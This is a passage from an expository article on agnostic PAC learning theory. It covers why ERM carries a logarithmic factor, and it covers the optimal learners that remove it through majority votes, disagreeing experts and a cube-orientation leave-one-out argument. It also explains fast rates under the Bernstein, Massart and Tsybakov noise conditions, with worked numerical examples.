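An ordinary input appears about n/u times, with a standard deviation of about √(n/u), and a light input appears αn/u fewer times on average. To tell a light input from a single ordinary one, it would be enough for this difference to be a few standard deviations, as with the coins. But there are about 1/L* ordinary inputs for every light one. By chance, the d least frequent of them have counts about √(2·ln(1/L*)) standard deviations below average, and they crowd out the light inputs unless α is large enough. The learner therefore still fails when α is a small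 constant times √(u·ln(1/L*)/n). Each wrong choice costs at least α/u. If half of the choices are wrong, the excess risk is at least

α·d/(2u), which is of order √(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n).

The logarithm arises in the same way as the ln N in the union bound.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.01, take α = 1/2 and u = 500. The 10 light inputs appear about 10 times each and the 490 others about 20 times. Given one light input and one ordinary input, the learner would identify the light one about 97% of the time by comparing their counts. But about 5 of the 490 ordinary inputs appear 10 times or fewer, as do about 6 of the light ones, so the 10 least frequent inputs include 4 or 5 ordinary ones. Each of these adds about 0.001 to the risk, so the excess risk is about 0.0045, nearly half of L*.

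In the realizable setting, every proper learner has a risk of at least a constant times (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least δ, for some class and distribution. The part that depends on d comes from setting α = 1 in the same construction, so the light inputs never occur and the best hypothesis has zero error. Suppose d = 10, n = 10,000 and there are 1,900 ordinary inputs. The sample misses each ordinary input with probability exp(−10,000/1,900), or 0.5%, so it misses about 10 of them. The 10 light inputs are also missing, and the learner can't tell the two groups apart. About half of its 10 choices are therefore wrong, and each wrong choice adds 1/1,900 to its risk, for a total of about 0.0026. The lower bound for all learners, d/(2e(n+1)), is about 0.0002.

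These results for proper learners apply only to particular classes, unlike Audibert's bound. They do not cover thresholds, for example, because ERM's error there has no logarithmic factor when L* = 0.

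## Which learners reach the limit?

For some classes, every proper learner has an extra logarithmic factor in its error, so a learner that attains the two-part bound for all classes must be improper. Steve Hanneke found the first such learner for L* = 0 in 2016. A learner that attains the bound for every L* appeared in August 2026.

### Voting when the best error is zero

In 1994 Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found an improper rule whose expected risk for L* = 0 is of order d/n, without ERM's factor of ln(n/d). Hanneke's learner, which builds on one by Hans Simon, achieves risk of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. It takes a majority vote of many ERM classifiers trained on selected parts of the data. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved the same guarantee for bagging, a common heuristic that trains each classifier on a random subsample.

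Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, studied a learner that splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each and predicts the majority label. They proved that its expected risk has the optimal order and conjectured a matching high-probability bound. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture with a constant of 10⁷.

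Voting removes the logarithm because the majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. Let p(x) be the probability that ERM, trained on a random block of m examples, mislabels the input x. The expected risk of a single ERM classifier is the mean of p(x) over random inputs. The classifiers are trained on independent blocks, so two given classifiers both mislabel x with probability p(x)².

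Inputs with a large p(x) are rare. Let G be the set of inputs with p(x) > a, and let β be its probability. A block contains about βm points of G, and ERM labels all of them correctly, so its error rate inside G should be of order d·ln(1/a)/(βm). But on average this error rate is above a, which limits β to about d·ln(1/a)/(am). The exact version that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove is

P(p(X) > a) ≤ (160/(am))·(d·ln(e/a) + 1).

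The mean of p is the integral of this probability over a. Because of the factor 1/a, the integral grows at least like ln(m/d). The mean of p² is the integral of 2a·P(p(X) > a), in which the factor a cancels:

E[p(X)²] ≤ (320/m)·∫₀¹ (d·ln(e/a) + 1) da = 320·(2d + 1)/m.

There are three pairs of classifiers and m = n/3, so the expected risk of the majority vote is at most 2880·(2d + 1)/n, with no logarithmic factor.

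*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) gives an even more elementary proof for bagging. The paper studies inputs that an adversary may alter, but its theorems cover ordinary classification as the case in which no alteration is possible. Its rule runs ERM on every subset of the sample and takes the majority vote. Suppose we hide each of m examples in turn, apply the rule to the others, and find that it mislabels q of the hidden examples.

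For each of these q examples, at least half of the subsets that omit it produce a hypothesis that mislabels it. That is at least a quarter of all subsets. A random subset's hypothesis therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q examples on average, and at least one subset in 16 must mislabel q/5 or more of them. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ different patterns of mistakes on the q examples. So some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes comes from at least 2ᵐ/(16·(eq/d)ᵈ) subsets. But ERM makes no mistakes on its own training data, so all these subsets omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets. Hence

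2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)ᵈ,

which is false for q > 60d. The rule makes at most 60d held-out mistakes, however large the sample is.

### What goes wrong with noise

Both proofs rely on ERM making no mistakes on its training data, but when L* > 0 it usually makes some, and the three classifiers in a vote may share most of them. If all three are close to h*, each pair errs together on a fraction of inputs close to L*. Summing over the three pairs then gives a bound of about 3L* on the majority's risk, even if the true risk is close to L*.

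The actual risk of a majority vote can also exceed the average risk of its voters. Suppose that 51% of the voters err on the same 2% of inputs and that nobody errs elsewhere. The voters' average risk is 1.02%, but the majority's risk is 2%. In general, the majority's risk can be up to twice the average. This factor of two is harmless when the average is of order K/n. But when L* = 0.01 and K/n = 0.0005, doubling the risk adds 0.01, whereas the two-part bound would keep the risk within about 0.003 of L*.

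In 2024 Hanneke and colleagues wrote that none of the ideas behind the realizable results seemed to generalise easily to the agnostic setting. Their learner, DisagreeingExperts, is based on a different idea and was the first with a better guarantee than ERM for L* > 0.

### Pairs of experts that disagree

The "experts" are the near-optimal hypotheses that ERM might return. ERM already avoids the logarithm in the square-root term if they all nearly agree. The new step handles the case where two experts h₁ and h₂ disagree on more than about an L*/ln(1/L*) fraction of inputs.

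Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

L(h₁) + L(h₂) = P(h₁ ≠ h₂) + 2·P(both wrong).

Suppose L* = 0.01 and the experts disagree on L*/ln(1/L*) = 0.22% of inputs. If we ignore their small excess risks, the left side is 0.02, so both are wrong on 0.89% of inputs. The learner splits off the small region where they disagree, and on the rest the best error is at most about 0.89%, which is 11% lower than L*.

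It then looks for another pair of disagreeing experts on the remaining region, and repeats this until it finds none or the best error there has fallen to about L*/ln(1/L*). At L* = 0.01 this takes roughly 16 rounds. The lower error compensates for the logarithm in ERM's square-root term, which is of order √(L*·d/n) when L*/ln(1/L*) replaces L*.

The learner runs ERM separately on the region where some pair disagrees. Hanneke and colleagues show that this region has probability p ≤ 8L*, so it contains about pn examples. The crude worst-case bound on the excess risk inside it is √(K/(pn)). Since inputs fall there only with probability p, the contribution to the total is

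p·√(K/(pn)) = √(p·K/n) ≤ √(8L*·K/n),

which has the right order.

The recursion works only if a round's gain, about L*/ln(1/L*), is larger than the uncertainty in ERM's estimates. Even with all n examples available in each round, this would require L* to be above about d·ln³(1/L*)/n. The rounds have to share the data, and the proof requires L* to be at least a constant times ln⁹(n/d)·K/n. Below that level the guarantee comes from ERM, which the learner also runs, choosing between the two results on held-out data. ERM's square-root term is then at most

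√(L*·K·ln(n/d)/n) ≤ ln⁵(n/d)·K/n.

This is where the factor ln⁵(n/d) in the linear term of the theorem comes from:

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ C·( √(L*·K/n) + ln⁵(n/d)·K/n ).

With d = 45 and n = 100,000, the factor is about 27,000, which makes the linear term exceed 1 even for C = 1. If we set the other constants to 1 as well, ln⁹(n/d)·d/n falls below 1 only when n is above about 2.5·10¹³ times d, or about 10¹⁵ examples for d = 45. The theorem therefore shows that, in the limit of large samples, the logarithm in ERM's square-root term is avoidable for every fixed L*.

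### A constant factor on the best error

The next result covers the opposite end of the range. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, construct a computationally efficient learner by aggregating ERM classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ its risk satisfies

L(ĥ) ≤ c·L* + C·( √(L*·K/n) + K/n ), with c ≤ 2.1.

The linear term has no logarithm, but the excess risk now includes an additional term (c − 1)·L*, which can be as large as 1.1·L*. When L* is at most a few times K/n, a larger constant C covers this term. With K = 50 and n = 100,000, K/n is 0.0005. If L* is also 0.0005, the additional term is up to 0.00055, about half of the two-part expression with constant 1. If L* = 0.01, it is up to 0.011, four times the two-part expression of 0.0027. The additional term does not depend on n, so when L* = 0.01 and n grows to 10 million,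 it stays the same while the two-part expression falls to 0.0002.

Asilis and colleagues left open whether c could be lowered to 1. Their learner was optimal when L* was at most of order K/n, and DisagreeingExperts was optimal when L* was above order ln⁹(n/d)·K/n. No known learner was optimal between those two thresholds.

### Predicting a hidden label

The learner of Mathiasen and colleagues closes this gap. It starts from a simpler task than learning, which is to predict one hidden label given n inputs and all their other labels. The leave-one-out error is the average error when each label is hidden in turn.

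The 2ⁿ possible labellings of the n inputs can be represented as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two labellings that differ in one label. Hiding one label leaves two possible labellings, joined by an edge, and predicting the label means choosing one of them. A prediction rule is therefore an orientation of the cube, which puts an arrow on every edge pointing to the labelling that the rule predicts. The rule errs when the true labelling is at the tail of the arrow, so if each label is hidden in turn, the number of mistakes is the number of arrows that leave the true labelling, as *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) also explains.

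The cube has n·2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, and a rule makes one mistake on each edge, at one of its ends. Every rule therefore makes the same total number of mistakes over all labellings, an average of n/2 per labelling, as it must for random labels. A good rule can only move the mistakes to labellings that are far from every hypothesis in the class. Let ρ(v) be the distance of a labelling v from the class, the smallest number of labels in which v differs from a hypothesis. If v is the true labelling, ρ(v) = n·L̂*, where L̂* is the smallest empirical risk in the class.

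For three inputs on a line, the class of thresholds produces the labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111. The eight possible labellings are the corners of a cube with 12 edges, and each of the four that thresholds don't produce is at distance 1 from the class.

### Weights from ERM on half the points

To decide where the arrows should point, Mathiasen and colleagues run ERM on a random set T that contains each input independently with probability 1/2. Let f be a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on T when the labelling is v. The weight w(v, i) is the probability that f disagrees with v on input i, given that i is not in T.

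For example, suppose that the first two of the three inputs have the label 1 and the third label is hidden. T is equally likely to contain neither visible input, only the first, only the second, or both. If ERM breaks ties in favour of the hypothesis with the fewest 1s, it predicts 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the third input in these four cases. The weight is therefore 1/4 at 111 and 3/4 at 110.

The two weights on an edge always add up to 1 because the labellings at its ends differ only in a label outside ERM's training sample. ERM therefore returns the same hypothesis for both labellings, and this hypothesis gets that label wrong for exactly one of them.

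The table gives the sum of the three weights of each labelling, which is the expected number of mistakes of random-half ERM. The last column shows the mistakes of a deterministic rule whose arrows point away from the end with the larger weight. Two edges have equal weights at both ends, and there the arrow points to the threshold labelling.

| Labelling | Distance from the class | Sum of weights | Arrows leaving |
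|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

Both columns add up to 12. The thresholds account for only 4.25 of the 12 in one column and for 3 in the other.

The central lemma limits the weights for any class, any labelling v and any set D of inputs:

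the sum of w(v, i) over i in D ≤ ρ(v) + W(D).

Here W(D) is 2|D| times the Rademacher complexity on the inputs in D. It equals twice the expected value of the largest sum Σεᵢeᵢ(f) over hypotheses f, where the εᵢ are random signs and the eᵢ(f) are error indicators. Chaining shows that W(D) is at most 60√(d·|D|), where d is the VC dimension. The proof uses the VC dimension only for this bound.

The proof of the lemma is short. An input is outside T with probability 1/2, so the sum of the weights is twice the expected number of mistakes that f makes on inputs in D but outside T. Let εᵢ be +1 if input i is outside T and −1 if it is inside. Then

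mistakes outside T = mistakes inside T + Σεᵢeᵢ(f),

with all three counts restricted to D. Twice the expected value of the signed sum is at most W(D), since the maximum over all hypotheses is at least the value for f. As for the mistakes inside T, f makes the fewest possible there, so it makes no more than the hypothesis closest to v. That hypothesis makes ρ(v) mistakes in all, and on average half of them fall inside T. Doubling the half gives exactly ρ(v).

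Earlier proofs lacked this step. In 1999 Philip Long oriented the same cube so that at most about 15·(ρ(v) + d) arrows leave v. That bound has the right order but multiplies the best error by 15, whereas the coefficient of ρ(v) in the lemma is 1.

With D equal to all n inputs, the lemma bounds the leave-one-out error of random-half ERM by L̂* + 60√(d/n), which is only the worst-case rate. Random-half ERM returns ERM's hypothesis on a randomly chosen half, so it is a randomised proper learner and cannot avoid the logarithm that such learners incur on some classes. A better rule is possible because the lemma allows other choices of D.

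### From weights to arrows

Taking the majority on each edge, as in the table, could double the number of mistakes. Hall's theorem, from graph theory, does better. Suppose each labelling v has a whole-number capacity c(v). If every set U of labellings has total capacity at least the number of edges with both ends in U, the theorem guarantees an orientation in which at most c(v) arrows leave each v.

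To apply it we need to count the edges inside an arbitrary set U. The two weights on an edge add up to 1, so the number of edges in U equals the sum of the weights on them. Let g(v) be the number of neighbours that v has in U. The lemma, with D as the set of g(v) directions leading to these neighbours, gives

edges in U ≤ Σ ( ρ(v) + 60√(d·g(v)) ), summed over v in U.

Suppose first that all labellings in U have the same distance ρ from the class, and let g be their average number of neighbours in U. Every edge has two ends, so there are g/2 edges per labelling, and since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average,

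g/2 ≤ ρ + 60√(d·g) ≤ ρ + g/4 + 3600d.

The unknown g is on both sides, as the excess risk was in the proof for finite classes. Solving for it gives g ≤ 4ρ + 14,400d, and putting this back under the root gives

60√(d·g) ≤ 120√(d·ρ) + 7200d.

A set that lies close to the class therefore cannot have many internal edges per labelling, and so the square root shrinks with ρ. For sets with mixed distances, Mathiasen and colleagues weight each labelling by 1/√(ρ(v) + 3601d). Neighbours' distances differ by at most 1, so their weights are nearly equal and the calculation goes through with almost the same constants. After rounding the capacities up to whole numbers, Hall's theorem yields an orientation in which at most ρ(v) + 120√(d·ρ(v)) + 7202d arrows leave v. Dividing by n turns this into a bound on the leave-one-out error:

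leave-one-out error ≤ L̂* + 120√(d·L̂*/n) + 7202·d/n.

It has the form of the two-part bound and holds for every sequence of inputs and labels, with no probability involved.

Mathiasen and colleagues report in an appendix that they arrived at the lemma by using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and later GPT-5.6 Sol to study simple classes, first thresholds and intervals and then axis-parallel rectangles. These examples led them to the argument with random halves. They later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the lemma's statement and hints for the remaining steps, but no hint for proving the lemma. It produced an essentially correct proof outline in 11 of 16 runs.

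### From hidden labels to new examples

As before, a new input x and t training examples give t + 1 inputs with one label hidden. The learner applies the rule for t + 1 inputs to every ordering of them, since the orientation may depend on the order, and its score for x is the fraction of orderings in which the rule predicts the label 1. All t + 1 examples come from the same distribution, so the expected risk after t examples equals the expected leave-one-out error on t + 1.

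This controls the average over samples, but the theorem has to hold with probability 1 − δ for small δ. Even for L* = 0, some rules of this type have an optimal expected risk but fail about as often as Markov's inequality allows. A technique that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy introduced in 2023 for the realizable setting fixes this. The learner sets aside a third of the n examples for later. With k = n/3, it computes the score from the first t of the remaining examples for every t from k to 2k − 1, and averages the k scores.

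The analysis uses example number t + 1 to test the score trained on the first t examples. Let Δ be the loss of this score on the test example minus the loss of h* on it. The k test results are not independent, because later scores depend on earlier examples, so Bernstein's inequality does not apply. David Freedman's inequality from 1975 covers such sums as long as each term has mean zero given everything that came before it. If the terms are at most 2 and their variances, given the past, add up to at most V, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sum is at most

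√(2V·ln(1/δ)) + (2/3)·ln(1/δ).

The proof applies this inequality twice, first going forwards in time. Each test example is independent of the past, so Δ has mean L(score) − L* given the past. Its variance is at most L(score) + L*, which is the excess risk plus 2L*, just as for a finite class. The sum of the excess risks is therefore close to the sum of the observed Δ.

We take the examples in reverse order. Suppose we know which examples are the first m but not their order. Each is then equally likely to be the last, and the score depends only on the set of the other m − 1, so the expected loss on the last example is the leave-one-out error on the m examples. By the leave-one-out bound, this is at most L̂(h*) + 120√(d·L̂(h*)/m) + 7202·d/m, where L̂(h*) is the error rate of h* on these examples. The mean of Δ is therefore at most the last two terms. By a second use of Freedman's inequality,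 the observed sum is not much larger than the sum of these means.

Combining the two steps, the averaged score has a risk of at most

L* + 17,000·( √(L*·(d + ln(3/δ))/k) + (d + ln(3/δ))/k )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where its risk is that of a randomised classifier that predicts 1 with a probability equal to the score.

### Choosing a threshold

A deterministic classifier must turn the score into a label. The majority rule, which predicts 1 when the score is at least 1/2, can double the risk. Mathiasen and colleagues instead choose the threshold from the data.

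Suppose a threshold u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A classifier that predicts 1 when the score is at least u then predicts 1 with probability equal to the score, as the randomised classifier does. The average risk over all thresholds therefore equals the risk of the randomised classifier, and at least one threshold has a risk no higher than this average. In the example where 51% of voters err on 2% of inputs, suppose the correct label on those inputs is 1, so the score there is 0.49, and the score equals the correct label everywhere else. Any threshold between 0 and 0.49 then makes no mistakes.

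The learner finds a good threshold by ERM on the k examples it set aside. Competing thresholds differ on nested sets of inputs, so their errors overlap and the bound for ERM has no logarithm here. This gives the two-part bound for every L*, with the constant 2·10⁸. Unlike DisagreeingExperts, this learner does not need δ as an input or an estimate of L* from part of the sample.

### What it would take to run it

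Most of the constant 2·10⁸ comes from the threshold step, whose bound multiplies the square root of the score's risk by 223,000. That risk contains the factor 17,000, whose square root is about 130, so the product is about 3·10⁷. Replacing k with n multiplies this by up to six.

ERM has a better guarantee than the optimal learner at any realistic sample size. When L* = 0, the relative deviation bound limits ERM's risk to 4·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n. The optimal learner's bound is smaller only when ln(2en/d) exceeds 5·10⁷, which requires an n with more than 21 million digits. The true constants may be far smaller, but no proof so far shows an advantage over ERM at a realistic n.

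The construction proves that an optimal learner exists, but it takes too much computation to run on a data set of ordinary size. For 30 inputs the cube has about a billion corners and 16 billion edges, and for 100,000 inputs the number of corners has more than 30,000 digits. The learner would also need an orientation for each of k sample sizes, and new ones for every input it classifies, because the orientation depends on the inputs.

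Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, predicts a hidden label without using the cube. The rule flips each known label with probability β, a random number between 0 and 1/2. It then finds the fewest mistakes that any hypothesis makes on the flipped data, once with the hidden label set to 0 and once with it set to 1. These two counts differ by at most one. The rule averages their difference over all possible flips and leans towards the label with the lower average count.

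The proof follows the expected value of the fewest possible mistakes, Φ(β), as β grows. At β = 0 the labels are the true ones, and Φ is ρ(v). At β = 1/2 they are random, and Φ is n/2 − W/2, where W is W(D) for the whole set of inputs. The derivative of Φ turns out to be the sum of exactly the differences that the rule averages. Integrating from 0 to 1/2 shows that the rule makes exactly

ρ(v) + W/2

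mistakes in expectation, on every labelling v. In the three-input example W = 2, so the rule makes one expected mistake on each threshold labelling and two on each of the others.

The extra W/2 does not depend on how far v is from the class. Dividing it by n gives a term of order √(d/n) regardless of L*, so Zou obtains the worst-case rate and not the two-part bound. To do better near the class, a rule has to make more extra mistakes elsewhere, as the orientation of Mathiasen and colleagues does. Zou's exact computation also needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ label sequences. The advantage of Zou's approach is that it extends to classes whose hypotheses are undefined on some inputs, where ERM can fail.

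The learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri comes closest to being practical. For L* > 0 it drops the cube and runs ERM on random halves of each prefix of the sample, averages the predictions over halves and prefixes, and chooses one threshold on held-out data. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the two-part bound for this learner at every L*, again with an unspecified constant. The exact version averages over all subsets, but a sparse version draws only a sample of them. It needs only calls to ERM, which can run in parallel. Apart from the prefixes and the learned threshold, this is bagging as practitioners have long used it.

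The cube argument is specific to two labels. With more than two, a hidden label leaves several possible labellings instead of an edge, and the natural generalisation of the proof depends on a dimension that may be infinite even for learnable classes. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, therefore take another route. Their learner first uses part of the data to draw up a short menu of plausible labels for each input, and then learns to choose from the menu. Up to logarithmic factors, its excess risk is

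√(L*·d_N/n) + d_DS/n.

The two terms now contain different measures of complexity. The Natarajan dimension d_N is the largest number of inputs at which functions in the class can produce every combination of two labels per input. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension d_DS is at least as large and determines whether the class is learnable. The error from correct labels missing from the menu of candidate labels depends on d_DS, and the error from wrong choices within the menu depends on d_N. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, and the proof checker Lean has verified their main theorems.

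## When is learning fast even though the best error is large?

The two-part bound is of order K/n only if L* is at most about K/n, but some problems with L* = 0.2 or 0.4 also have an excess risk of that order. In both cases, learning is fast because the excess loss D (the loss of h minus the loss of h* on one example) has a small variance. This variance is at most P(h ≠ h*). If L* is small, hypotheses with a small excess risk rarely err, so they rarely disagree with h*. Whatever L* is, the variance is also small if every hypothesis with a small excess risk makes nearly the same predictions as h*.

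### The Bernstein condition

For a finite class, with a = ln(N/δ)/n, the excess risk Δ of ERM's output satisfies

Δ ≤ √(2V·a) + (2/3)·a

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is an upper bound on the variance of its excess loss. With no assumptions about the labels, the best available choice was V = Δ + 2L*. As Δ shrinks, the leftover 2L* stays, and it contributes 2√(L*·a), which is the square-root term.

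The Bernstein condition requires V to vanish along with the excess risk. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, state it with two constants, B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1. Every h in the class must satisfy

E[(loss of h − loss of h*)²] ≤ B·(L(h) − L*)^β.

For classification error, the left-hand side of the condition is P(h ≠ h*), the probability that h and h* disagree. With β = 0 and B = 1 the condition always holds, so it can't give a faster rate. With β = 1 it requires the probability of disagreement to be at most proportional to the excess risk. This is automatic when L* = 0, because h* then makes no errors and the probability of disagreement equals the excess risk.

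To find the rate, put V = B·Δ^β in the inequality for ERM. If the square root is the larger of the two terms, Δ is at most 2√(2B·Δ^β·a), and dividing by Δ^(β/2) and squaring gives Δ^(2−β) ≤ 8B·a. Otherwise Δ is at most (4/3)·a, which is smaller still whenever 8B·a ≤ 1. If 8B·a > 1 the result is trivial, so in every case

Δ ≤ (8B·a)^(1/(2−β)).

Up to constants, this is (K/n)^(1/(2−β)), which does not contain L*. The table gives its value for K = 50 and n = 100,000, with all constants set to 1.

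| β | Rate | Value | Improvement from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (K/n)^(1/2) | 0.022 | 3.2 times |
| 1/2 | (K/n)^(2/3) | 0.0063 | 4.6 times |
| 3/4 | (K/n)^(4/5) | 0.0023 | 6.3 times |
| 1 | K/n | 0.0005 | 10 times |

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose h* always predicts the clean label, but each label in the data is flipped with probability 0.2. Then L* = 0.2. Where h and h* disagree, h errs with probability 0.8 and h* with probability 0.2. Elsewhere they make the same mistakes. The excess risk Δ of h is therefore 0.6·P(h ≠ h*), so the variance of its excess loss is at most Δ/0.6. This is the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B = 1/0.6.

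*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) gives a rate of order ln(N/δ)/((1−2f)·n) for labels that flip with probability f. With L* = f = 0.2, K = ln(N/δ) = 50 and n = 100,000, this rate is about 0.0008, whereas the square-root term √(L*·K/n) is 0.01.

The difference comes from how often a hypothesis h disagrees with h*. Suppose h has an excess risk of 0.01. Under random flips it disagrees with h* on 1.7% of inputs, or about 1,670 of the 100,000 examples. On these, h* has an expected lead of about 1,000 correct predictions over h, with a standard deviation of only 33. If we know only that L* = 0.2, the two hypotheses might disagree on as many as 41% of inputs. The expected lead is still 1,000, but its standard deviation is now about 200. A lead of five standard deviations is not enough for a class with K = 50, because the union bound has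 to allow for deviations of about √(2K) = 10 standard deviations.

A direct argument, much like the one for L* = 0, gives a better constant. Let p = P(h ≠ h*). The average of 2^(−D) is

1 − p + p·(0.2·2 + 0.8·½) = 1 − 0.2p.

If h makes no more training mistakes than h*, the sum of D over the sample is at most zero, so the product of the n factors 2^(−D) is at least 1. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of such a product by (1 − 0.2p)ⁿ ≤ exp(−0.2pn). A union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's output has p ≤ 5a and therefore excess risk at most 3a. For a million hypotheses, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound on the excess risk is 0.0005. For the same numbers and L* = 0.2, the sharper finite-class bound was 0.012 and Hoeffding's was 0.019.

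The argument works because the average of exp(−λD) is at most 1 for some λ > 0. Here any λ up to ln 4 works, and the calculation used ln 2. Van Erven and colleagues call the requirement that such a λ exists the central condition, and prove that for bounded losses it is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with β = 1, apart from constants.

### Massart's margin condition

The probability of a flip may vary from input to input. Let the bias of an input be the difference between the probabilities of its two labels, as for the coins in the lower bound. Suppose that h* predicts the more likely label at every input, which makes it the Bayes classifier, the classifier with the lowest possible error. Then disagreeing with h* at x raises the probability of error there by exactly the bias of x, and the excess risk of h is the sum of the biases of the inputs where h and h* disagree, weighted by the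 probabilities of those inputs.

Massart's condition requires h* to be the Bayes classifier and every input to have a bias of at least γ. This implies P(h ≠ h*) ≤ Δ/γ, which is the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B = 1/γ. Noise that flips each label with probability at most 0.2 satisfies Massart's condition with γ = 0.6, even if the probability varies between inputs.

For a class of VC dimension d, Massart and Nédélec bound the expected excess risk of ERM by a constant times

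(d/(γn))·(1 + ln(γ²n/d)) if γ > √(d/n),

and by a constant times √(d/n) for smaller γ. They also show that every learner has, for some distribution that satisfies the condition, an expected excess risk of at least a constant times the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(γn). For d = 45 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 0.021. Apart from the logarithm, the condition therefore begins to help once the likelier label has a probability of about 51% at every input.

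Massart and Nédélec's proof weights deviations differently from the relative deviation method. Relative deviation divides the gap between true and empirical risk by √L(h), which is never below √L*, even for hypotheses very close to h*. Massart and Nédélec instead use a weight tied to the excess risk, so the permitted deviation shrinks as h approaches h*.

The logarithm is necessary for some classes. For half-spaces in k ≥ 2 dimensions, Massart and Nédélec prove that no learner can do better than a constant times (1−γ)·(k/(γn))·(1 + ln(γ²n/k)). They did not know whether the factor 1 − γ could be removed. It cannot be removed entirely, because Hanneke's 2016 majority vote has a risk of order k/n, without a logarithm, when γ = 1 and there is no noise.

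The d coins in the general lower bound have bias γ and a total probability q of at most about d/(γ²n), since otherwise the learner could tell which way they lean. Wrong guesses on these coins add about qγ = d/(γn) to the error. This grows as γ falls, so the worst coins are as close to fair as possible for the given L*. For L* = 0.2, d = 45 and n = 100,000, they have a bias of about 0.034 and cover 40% of the inputs. A fixed lower bound on the bias rules out these coins once n is large enough. If every bias in this example is at least 0.6, the coins whose lean the learner can't determine have a total probability of only about 0.001.

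### Tsybakov's noise condition

Massart's condition fails if the probability of the label 1 passes smoothly through 1/2, as it does in logistic regression when inputs occur arbitrarily close to the boundary. A weaker condition, which Mammen and Tsybakov introduced in 1999 and Tsybakov refined in 2004, allows nearly fair labels but makes them rare. It still requires h* to be the Bayes classifier, and for some A > 0, some β between 0 and 1 and all t > 0 it requires

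P(bias of X ≤ t) ≤ A·t^(β/(1−β)).

The Bernstein condition with the same β follows from splitting the inputs on which h and h* disagree by their bias. For any t > 0, those with bias at most t have probability at most A·t^(β/(1−β)). Those with larger bias have probability at most Δ/t, because at each of them h's error probability exceeds that of h* by more than t. Setting t = Δ^(1−β) makes both bounds proportional to Δ^β, so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ (A+1)·Δ^β.

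For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the label be 1 with probability x, and let the class be the thresholds. The best threshold, h*, is at 1/2, and its error L* is 1/4. A threshold h at distance u from 1/2 disagrees with h* on a fraction u of inputs, but most of these have nearly fair labels, so the excess risk Δ is only u². Hence P(h ≠ h*) = √Δ, β is 1/2, and the excess risk is of order (K/n)^(2/3).

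The coin calculation confirms the exponent. Under Tsybakov's condition, coins of bias γ have total probability at most about γ^(β/(1−β)). Setting this equal to d/(γ²n) gives γ = (d/n)^((1−β)/(2−β)), so the excess error d/(γn) is (d/n)^(1/(2−β)).

ERM's guarantee under this condition multiplies d/n by an extra factor of ln(n/d), and for twenty years nobody knew whether any learner could avoid that factor. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) show in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* that there is a learner whose excess risk, for large enough n, is at most a constant times ((d + ln(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−β)).

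The algorithm separates the inputs into regions of increasing noise. In each round it looks for two hypotheses that are nearly optimal on the remaining region and make almost the same number of training mistakes, but disagree often. Two good hypotheses can disagree often only where the bias is small, so the algorithm moves the inputs where they disagree into a noisier region. When it finds no more such pairs, the inputs it has not moved satisfy the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and some constant B. The next round repeats this on the noisier region with B twice as large, and about log log(n/d) rounds are enough.

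In the last region, the labels are nearly fair coin flips, but the region has a small probability p, so the worst-case bound for ERM inside it contributes only √(p·d/n). With β = 1/2, d = 45, n = 100,000 and constants set to 1, p is 0.077 and the contribution is 0.0059, which equals (d/n)^(2/3).

Finally, the learner returns any member of the class that has close to the fewest training mistakes in every region at once. Such a member exists because h* qualifies. The learner is therefore proper, even though no proper learner can avoid the logarithm for every class when L* = 0. The result is also consistent with the lower bound for half-spaces, since that bound concerns β = 1 and the constant in the new proof grows like 1/(1−β).

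### When h* is only the best of a wrong class

Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions both assume that the class contains the Bayes classifier. The Bernstein condition can hold without this assumption, and when it does, the rate (K/n)^(1/(2−β)) still applies. But if the class does not contain the Bayes classifier, low noise no longer guarantees the Bernstein condition.

Suppose the class consists of the two constant classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and a fixed function labels 50.1% of inputs 1 and the rest 0. There is no noise, so every input has bias 1. But L* is 0.499, and the two hypotheses disagree on every input although their risks differ by only 0.002. With β = 1, the Bernstein condition needs B = 500, and B grows without limit as the split approaches 50:50. Choosing between the hypotheses is like finding which side of a nearly fair coin is more likely. In 100,000 examples, the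 better hypothesis makes 200 fewer errors on average, but the standard deviation of this difference is 316.

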